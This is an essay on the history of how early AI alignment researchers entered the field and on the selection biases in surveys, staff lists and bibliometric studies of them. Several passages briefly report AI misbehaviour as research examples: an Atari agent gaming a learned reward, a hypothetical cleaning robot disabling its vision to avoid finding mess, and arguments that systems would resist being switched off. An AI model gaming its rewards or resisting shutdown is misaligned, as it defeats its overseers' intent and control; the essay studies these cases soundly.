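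There is less evidence about Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's transcript shows only that by October 2013 he knew MIRI well enough to criticise its strategy. Legg told Patel that he had known Amodei since about 2005 and had talked with him "on and off" about AGI safety. A friend in AI research may therefore have introduced Amodei to the problem, but Legg did not say when they first discussed it or claim to have started Amodei's interest. Without Amodei's own account of his first contact with the problem, this evidence is not enough to establish how he entered the field.

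Conversations of this kind could have drawn in other people at DeepMind. Legg told TIME that he used to talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how they reacted. Many found it "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future. She was not a researcher, but a researcher could have become concerned in the same way, during a job interview at an AI company. A survey might record this as personal contact without showing that it happened in the course of an ordinary career in AI.

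### The first safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI

Transformer describes DeepMind in the early 2010s as a place for people who wanted to build very intelligent AI for humanity's benefit, with more freedom and resources for alignment than a university could offer. Legg remembers having that freedom but finding hardly anyone to use it. He told Patel that DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013, and that this person agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared that dropping other AI research would damage his career. The recruit had already published on AGI safety, so his interest in the problem predated the job.

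The team was still so small when Leike applied that all three founders interviewed him. He was there by 2017. In early 2018 he told Wiblin and Harris that the team still had few people and that he wished it had more. By December 2019 the technical AGI safety team had three groups. One studied what incentives AI agents would have in different situations, another examined how existing agents made decisions, and the third, which Leike led, tried to make agents act as their users intended.

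Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar also joined DeepMind's safety team. Krakovna had come through the Boston meetups, and Kumar had read the Sequences before his doctorate. The paths of four members, these two plus Legg and Leike, are known in some detail, and none of the four clearly became concerned through their own machine learning research. They may not be typical, because someone who moved from another DeepMind team out of interest in the problems would have had less to say about how they entered the field, and fewer people would have asked them.

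OpenAI's safety researchers had varied backgrounds too. They included Amodei, Paul Christiano, who had taken part in LessWrong's discussions, and Daniel Ziegler, who had left a machine learning doctorate. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and two others published a paper on learning from human preferences, the first result of a collaboration between the two companies. One of its aims was to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is very hard to specify in a formula. The system had three parts:

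1. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip.
2. A neural network learned to predict these choices and turned its predictions into a reward.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning program learned to collect as much of this reward as possible.

The method could fail if people stopped giving feedback. As the robot's behaviour changed, the network had to score movements unlike any in its training data, and it kept assigning rewards with great confidence. In later experiments with an Atari game, a program learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting and then turn away. The reward network scored each shot as if it were about to hit, so the program could collect the reward repeatedly without killing the spider.

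A machine learning researcher could work on problems like these without accepting any argument about superintelligence. Leike thought anyone who could do machine learning research already had the skills for safety research, because the two used the same tools and were "really the same problems". So there may be a fourth pattern, in which people start alignment work without being convinced by those arguments, because it is a good technical problem or because a colleague needs help. These people would most clearly have entered through machine learning, but they would probably be the least likely to write about it on LessWrong.

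### The Puerto Rico conference, CHAI and the fellowships

In January 2015, the month of the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, Russell drafted and was the first to sign an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more powerful. By April, thousands of people had signed it, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015).

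The letter made it easier for academics to say publicly that the subject was respectable, but it can't have turned many of them into alignment researchers. It was much easier to agree that somebody should do the research than to switch to it. The letter had thousands of signatories, which means at least 2,000, so even if all of the roughly fifty full-time alignment researchers of 2019 had signed, they would have been at most one signatory in forty.

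Elon Musk's $10 million for safety research gave academics a more practical reason to take part. It would pay for about 44 grants of $227,000, the amount Owain Evans and a colleague received, which is a lot for a field of perhaps thirty people. But the grants did not necessarily bring their recipients into alignment. Evans was already working on human preferences, and Kumar shared his grant with a researcher who was already at MIRI. The grants would be better evidence for the academic route if they had gone to people who had no previous interest in the problem and kept working on it after the money ran out.

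From 2016 CHAI gave doctoral students and interns a place to do alignment research within an ordinary computer science department, and by 2018 its Berkeley branch made up perhaps a fifth of the field. The interns whose paths are known came for reasons other than Russell's persuasion. *Superintelligence* had already drawn Alex Turner and Stephen Casper to alignment, and neither began in machine learning. Vael Gates, who met the communities through CHAI, is closer to an academic entrant but came from neuroscience.

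Open Philanthropy began funding fellowships for doctoral students in machine learning in 2018, late in the field's early period. A student who took one up that year would count as an early researcher only if they started alignment work within about two years, usually while still writing a thesis. The fellowships also went to people who already had places on doctoral programmes, so a fellowship could change a machine learning researcher's direction or just support the work they were already doing.

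### Who paid for the openings and who could fill them

One could argue that the academic route was never very separate from the others. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the conference and awarded the grants, grew partly out of Boston's LessWrong meetups. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the fellowships, had ties to effective altruism. Two of DeepMind's early investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, also gave money to the Singularity Institute. Transformer reports that federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, and that most organisations outside the companies therefore depend on donors who are worried about AI. On this view, researchers could move from AI departments into alignment only because people from these communities had created organisations and funding for that work.

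Other academics' attitudes lend this some support. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A doctoral student who became worried about AI in 2014 would have had trouble finding a supervisor for it, as Turner still did a few years later. Paying for equipment was less of an obstacle, because training a language model then took only a handful of graphics processors, which a university laboratory could afford. The student mainly needed a salary and a supervisor who took the subject seriously.

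But even with money, it was hard to find researchers at short notice. Leike told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that technical safety was so much shorter of talent than of funding that he would not worry about donating more. DeepMind could not find enough people who had a machine learning doctorate or equivalent experience and were also excited about safety. Leike advised students not to rush into safety research before they had learned to do research, and had noticed that people who tried to work independently too early tended not to succeed. He was recruiting for his own team, on a podcast that tried to steer people into such careers, so he had reason to stress the shortage. Still, his account fits with Legg's trouble in finding even one full-time researcher five years earlier, when DeepMind could presumably have paid for several.

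Some of the people who filled these posts had also been concerned about safety before the posts existed. Legg was interested in it by about 2008. Leike became interested in 2012, three years before the Puerto Rico conference, and DeepMind's first safety recruit had published on the subject before DeepMind hired him. Community money may have given them somewhere to do the work, but it cannot explain why they wanted to do it. Something Leike read online can explain his interest, and a member of one of the communities may well have written it.

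The sceptic therefore has a stronger case about posts than about skills, and neither side has much evidence on where the concern came from. Among early researchers, Russell is the most likely to have become concerned from within AI. Ondrej Bajgar, who grew worried at AI conferences, is a partial case. There are only two or three possible cases, but the accounts come from an unrepresentative set of interviewers. Both of Leike's interviews were with organisations that had ties to effective altruism or the rationalists, and such organisations are more likely to know researchers who already have ties to those communities.

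The clearest examples of the pattern come from after the early period. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped create deep learning and watched it improve for decades. Legg told TIME that both had thought he was "pretty crazy" to expect human-level AI by 2028. They changed their minds in 2023 and then predicted, with great trepidation, that it would arrive within five to twenty years. Few people knew the field better, but that knowledge had not been enough to alarm either of them when the early alignment researchers were starting work.

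## Testing the self-reports against samples, records and non-entrants

Most of the people who asked early alignment researchers how they got into the field were effective altruists, rationalists or funders of both. They had more trouble finding computer scientists who had never been to a meetup, so even honest answers could give a misleading picture of the field.

### How the choice of respondents changes the result

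Suppose that a share *p* of alignment researchers came from the effective altruist or rationalist communities. An organiser invites each of them to take a survey with probability *a*, and each of the other researchers with probability *b*. If everyone who receives an invitation replies, the share of respondents from the communities will be roughly

observed share = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, half come from the communities, so *p* = 0.5. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, the organiser invites 40 of the 50 community members and 15 of the other 50. Community members then make up 40 of the 55 respondents, or 73%, even if everyone answers accurately.

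A reader who sees only the 73% has to run the calculation backwards. If *s* is the observed share and *k* = *a* ÷ *b* is how many times likelier community members were to receive an invitation, then

true share = *s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)*k*)

An observed share of 73% fits very different fields:

| *k* | True share from the communities |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 2.7 | 50% |
| 5 | 35% |
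| 10 | 21% |

Nobody has measured *k* for any survey of early researchers, and it can greatly affect the results. For example, all eleven researchers in the EA Forum interviews knew effective altruism or the rationalist community. If only half the field did, a random sample of eleven would consist entirely of such researchers about once in 2,000 tries. If the interviewer was ten times as likely to pick a researcher who did as one who didn't (*k* = 10), it would happen about one time in three.

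To appear in a sample, a person must be invited, reply, and still be in the field when the study takes place, so *a* and *b* are the chances of doing all three. A researcher who tried alignment work in 2016 and went back to ordinary machine learning would not have been on anyone's list of safety researchers in 2022. The resulting distortion is called survivorship bias. Suppose that half of all early entrants came from the communities, and that 90% of these stayed but only 60% of the others did. Community members would then make up 60% of the people left to interview. They may well have been more likely to stay, since many of them had friends, housemates and funders in the field, but nobody has checked.

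Willingness to reply is hard to measure even with a complete list of the people asked. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) put two questions about the dangers of AI to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, CHAI and Open Philanthropy in May 2021, including a few who had recently left OpenAI. Bensinger worked at MIRI, as did 17 of the 117. Of the 44 respondents, five gave MIRI as their affiliation and 22 named somewhere else. Counting only these 27, 29% of the MIRI researchers replied and 22% of the rest, which makes *k* about 1.3. But the other 17 respondents named no affiliation. If none of them worked at MIRI, *k* was about 0.75, and if twelve did, it was 3.7.

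Bensinger started from staff lists, which are a better way to find researchers than a forum post because they don't depend on what people read. The lists still leave out professors at universities other than Oxford and Berkeley. Nobody gave DeepMind as an affiliation, so a team with several of the best-documented early researchers may be missing altogether. Bensinger asked about risk, not careers, so the answers don't show how anyone entered the field.

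The survey answers do provide a test of how well insiders know their colleagues. In 2017, after talking it over with a researcher outside MIRI, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would see a greater than 10% chance that unsolved safety problems would permanently ruin much of humanity's future. In the survey, 11 of the 19 researchers from those organisations did, or 58%. He attributed the gap partly to changes in the field since 2017, but also doubted that his original claim had been right. Remarks that "many" or "most" early researchers came through LessWrong are similar guesses, usually made without a survey to check them against.

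### The authors of an early safety paper

Author lists don't depend on people's memories or on who was invited to give an account. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five research problems using an imaginary cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase in its way or switch off its own vision so that it could find no more mess. All six authors worked at AI companies or universities.

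| Author | Affiliation in 2016 | Known contact with the communities by then | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | Knew MIRI well enough to criticise it in 2013 | Unknown |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | LessWrong discussions | LessWrong or academic AI |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley | LessWrong discussions, Future of Life Institute grant | LessWrong or computer science |
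| John Schulman | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dan Mané | Google Brain | Unknown | Unknown |

All six came from machine learning or computer science if judged by affiliation. At least two belonged to the communities if the test is having taken part in LessWrong's discussions, and Amodei would be a third if knowing MIRI were enough. First contact with the problem is closest to what people mean by a route, but none of the six can be placed with any confidence on that measure. Although the record is complete and accurate, the community share ranges from zero to a half depending on how one reads it.

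The paper's text suggests more distance from the communities than its acknowledgements do. Amodei and colleagues put FHI and MIRI in a separate "Futurist Community" that had not worked much on modern machine learning. They cite *Superintelligence* for extreme scenarios they consider unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents, so the citation is closer to a sign of disagreement than of influence. But they also thank Holden Karnofsky, Victoria Krakovna and Jessica Taylor, who was then at MIRI, alongside Jeff Dean and Ian Goodfellow from mainstream machine learning. The Future of Life Institute funded some of Christiano's work. The discussion of side effects refers to an informal 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong of FHI, and parts of the paper drew on earlier informal writing by two of its authors. One was probably Christiano, whose blog on AI alignment appears in the notes to 80,000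 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017).

Amodei's training is much better documented than his concern about safety. The Hertz Foundation's *Balancing AI Innovation and Safety* records a fellowship in 2007 and a prize in 2011 for his doctoral thesis on neural circuits, followed by jobs at Baidu, Google Brain and OpenAI. NDTV reports that he later told a podcast he was beginning to despair of people ever understanding biology when AlexNet, an early success of deep learning in image recognition, made him think that AI might. This account gives a reason for going into AI but doesn't show when he began to worry about it.

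### Papers, forum posts and staff lists

Alignment researchers' writings form a much larger record. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong that opened in 2018, and 707 papers from arXiv, a server where scientists post papers without waiting for peer review. The data run to March 2022, so they include a good deal of later work. A language model converted each text's title and summary into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and a second program used these to sort the texts into five groups.

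The programs weren't given the authors' names, but the groups had quite different authors. In the group on AI agents that act in an environment, the most frequent authors were Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, all professors at Berkeley. In the group on the conceptual foundations of alignment, they were Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Theoretical work mostly appeared on the forum and applied work on arXiv.

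Where people publish is a poor guide to where they came from, so this is not a reliable map of the LessWrong and machine learning routes. Armstrong, the most frequent author on foundations, had a doctorate in mathematics and a job at FHI. Steinhardt had taken part in LessWrong's discussions, yet he is the most frequent author in the group on systems such as language models, whose papers mostly appear on arXiv. Counting articles also gives a few people far too much weight, since a forum post can take just an afternoon to write. Armstrong has at least 239 articles across four groups, while the four Berkeley professors have a total of 141 in theirs.

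The forum's membership rules bias the record further. According to Transformer, prospective members have to win the trust of existing ones, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and doing alignment research for a living is not enough. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 post on the EA Forum, counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of them full-time researchers as far as its author knew. Treating those 94 as a list of the field would therefore limit it to people acceptable to LessWrong's regulars.

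The number of arXiv papers seemed to drop sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed some papers, because they had started from a collection made in 2020 and added newer ones by hand. They trained a program to distinguish alignment papers from other papers that alignment researchers cited, and ran it over arXiv's AI section. It flagged 4,621 papers as relevant. Adding these removed the apparent drop and raised arXiv's share of the two sources' total from a quarter to about 70%.

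The program was not very accurate. Given an alignment paper and a paper from a neighbouring subject, it would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four. Many of the 4,621 may therefore have little to do with alignment, and the true share could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

Lists of staff raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. On CFAR's 2019 list, 38 of the 66 researchers (58%) had attended a workshop. An annual literature review by a writer called Larks covered about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. If those 110 included all 66 on CFAR's list, and none of the others had attended a workshop, the share would be 35%. It would be somewhat higher if some of the others had attended, but using a longer list can lower the figure by a third even when the researchers' histories are the same.

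### What counts as alignment research

Kirchner and colleagues extended the collection in Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Riedel and Deibel left out any paper that its authors would probably have written even if they had no worries about such systems. They admit that judging motives is subjective, but without this rule they would have had to include every paper on topics such as adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system.

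The rule suits a bibliography meant to help donors and researchers who share those worries, but it causes a problem for testing how people entered the field because it selects authors by their concern about advanced AI. In 2019 that concern was much more common among effective altruists and rationalists than in computer science departments. If two researchers had run the same experiment on robustness, one because of *Superintelligence* and the other because a speech recognition system kept failing in noisy rooms, the database would include only the first.

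For 2019, Riedel and Deibel found 92 technical papers, 73 of them (79%) connected with organisations that focused at least partly on the safety of transformative AI. For 2020 they found 82, of which 50 (61%) had such a connection, and they could not explain the drop. They had covered other organisations less thoroughly, so both percentages are probably too high. The percentages also don't measure the community's share of the papers, because the organisations include DeepMind, OpenAI and CHAI.

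Riedel and Deibel's credit rules can also hide where people worked. They credit a paper to any listed safety organisation that employed an author or whose funding the paper acknowledges, dividing the credit equally. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is therefore credited half to OpenAI and half to the Future of Life Institute. Google Brain employed three of the six authors but gets no credit because it is not on the list.

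A broader definition of AI safety research gives much higher counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific research around the world, used a machine learning model to find articles on anything people commonly associate with AI safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that about 30,000 appeared between 2017 and 2022. Prominent topics included data poisoning, gender bias, algorithmic fairness and the detection of inputs unlike a system's training data. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, with Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers. Output roughly quadrupled over those years, so if it never fell from one year to the next, at least 2,000 of the articles date from 2019, compared with the 92 that Riedel and Deibel count for that year.

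Some of the extra articles are on subjects that alignment researchers also study. Coping with inputs unlike the training data is one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* uses overlaps like this to argue that effective altruists undercount academic work. Its author, then a doctoral student, estimates the share of academic AI research that is relevant to long-term safety as

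relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

Here *C* is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and *S* is the share that aims to make existing systems safe. *CS* is the fraction of capability work that also helps short-term safety, and *SL* is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps long-term safety. The post estimates that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI.

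Some invented values show how this affects the community share. If *C* is 0.9 and the other three are 0.1 each, the relevant share is 1.9%, or about 1,600 of 84,000 academics. The post describes "most" of Larks's 110 researchers as effective altruists or close to them. If "most" means 88, they are 80% of the narrow field but only 5% of the field with the 1,600 added. If *SL* is 0.01 instead, about 160 academics qualify, and the 88 are a third of the total. The 5% and one-third figures assume that none of the added academics belonged to the communities. Nobody knows the real values, so the result depends mostly on one's opinion about *SL*.

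Commenters on the post disputed how useful the academic work had been. One thought alignment probably needed researchers' full attention, and guessed that effective altruists and their associates had done about 70% of the work by value. Another pointed out that nobody considers animal welfare well covered just because universities employ many people who study animals. The author had already discounted each unit of academic work by 80% relative to work aimed at alignment, and still found the two contributions similar in size.

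The usefulness of someone's work to alignment hardly matters for a history of how people entered the field. An academic may have done something very useful for alignment while trying to fix a speech recogniser, but that person never took up alignment and has no entry to explain. The post includes Marcus Hutter's AIXI among academia's contributions, and AIXI did give Legg and Leike a research subject, but that doesn't make everyone who proved theorems about it an alignment researcher. The narrow definition is better here, as long as readers remember that it excludes many machine learning researchers from the start.

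Some people are still hard to classify, such as a doctoral student in 2017 who worked on robustness partly for its own sake and partly out of worry about advanced AI. Riedel and Deibel would have had to guess the student's motive from a paper. They note that some authors avoid mentioning transformative AI for the sake of appearances, so leaving it out is weak evidence that an author did not care about it.

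### Memory and dated documents

Researchers asked in 2020 what had influenced them in 2012 may name the text they now admire. Someone who spent those years among LessWrong readers will have heard the Sequences praised many times, and may come to remember a casual first reading as a turning point. Researchers may also leave out influences they no longer want to credit. Someone at an AI company who has come to think poorly of MIRI may prefer to cite a deep learning result as their starting point, and an academic may be reluctant to mention Harry Potter fan fiction.

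Dated documents limit such errors. If a post, thesis or technical report mentions an idea, its author knew of the idea by then. The document can also rule out influences that came later. Armstrong's 2010 report on utility indifference rules out *Superintelligence* as his introduction to the problem, and Legg's old interview, which probably predates HPMOR, very likely rules out the novel as what first worried him.

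Such documents are much worse at showing when an interest began. Legg could have been worried for years before the interview. Leike's thesis confirms what he later told interviewers, that he studied AIXI, but examiners don't ask candidates why they care about their subject. His statement that he was concerned about safety before the doctorate rests on his own memory.

Alex Turner's posts from the time support the order of events in his later accounts. Nate Soares's two early accounts differ on how he first came across Yudkowsky's writing, but both place him on the LessWrong route. So few cases give only a hint, but people may remember their route into the field better than the particular text that
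 led them there. Misremembering the text would matter a great deal when comparing HPMOR with the Sequences, but much less when comparing Yudkowsky's writing with machine learning as routes into the field.

### People who met the arguments and did not enter

Even an accurate memory of an influence doesn't show that the person would have stayed out of the field without it. A student who credits *Superintelligence* might have read Stuart Russell's work a year later and ended up in the same job. Estimating the effect of a book or conversation would require knowing what share of the people who encountered it entered the field, and what share of similar people entered without it. Surveys of researchers include only those who entered, so they can't provide either figure.

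Vael Gates, who had come to alignment through CHAI, collected some evidence about non-entrants. In February and March 2022, Gates spoke with 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they would have an incentive to prevent people from switching them off. These conversations are useful only for comparison, because alignment was better known by 2022 than in the early period.

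According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, 39% of the researchers had already heard of AI alignment, or about 38 people if all 97 answered. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates identified only three who were already working on it. So roughly a dozen AI researchers in the group knew of the problem but worked on something else for each one who worked on it. If the three had been asked how they entered the field, they might have named a book or essay that some of the others had also read.

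Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. None of that 15% had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have done something new anyway. Still, the interview seems to have changed far more people's beliefs than their work, and the interest they expressed during it was a poor guide to what they did later.

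If conviction was nearly as common among AI researchers before 2020, it can't be what set the early entrants apart. Some people told Gates they stayed out because they felt unqualified, and others because they wanted more literature on the subject. When Gates asked whether they would work on alignment, they tended to want a project close to their existing research and skills. *The role of academia in AI safety*, a post on the EA Forum, similarly suggests that excellent researchers who think the problem is important may be staying away because it is too vague. An early researcher who credits a book may therefore have differed from other readers mainly in having found a suitable project, supervisor or job, which interviewers will miss if they ask only what convinced people.

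Gates also found that people who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments. Hearing about the problem may have persuaded them over time. Or people inclined to worry about AI may have been the ones who read about it, in which case it would be wrong to credit their reading for a concern they already had.

The communities may also have kept some people out. According to Transformer, David Krueger, the Montreal AI professor, wrote on LessWrong that some of the site's unsupported claims led established researchers to conclude that its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and feel most certain. In 2023 he listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers,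 or they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. An academic who read only conference papers would have missed much of their work, and might have judged the field by LessWrong.

If the communities had brought in thirty people who would otherwise have stayed away and deterred ten who would otherwise have entered, they would have added twenty researchers to the field. A survey of the field would include the thirty but not the ten. Some of the ten might have studied robustness or interpretability under those names, in which case Riedel and Deibel's rule would probably have excluded them too.

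No one has estimated how many people the communities put off. Krueger and Naomi Saphra describe their academic colleagues' suspicion of the field, but neither reports having given up alignment work because of LessWrong. Krueger was close enough to the field in 2016 to give Amodei and colleagues detailed comments on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The colleagues who disliked the communities may never have been interested in the problem. To find out, somebody would have to ask AI researchers who considered alignment before 2020 and decided against it, since few of them are likely to have written about that decision.
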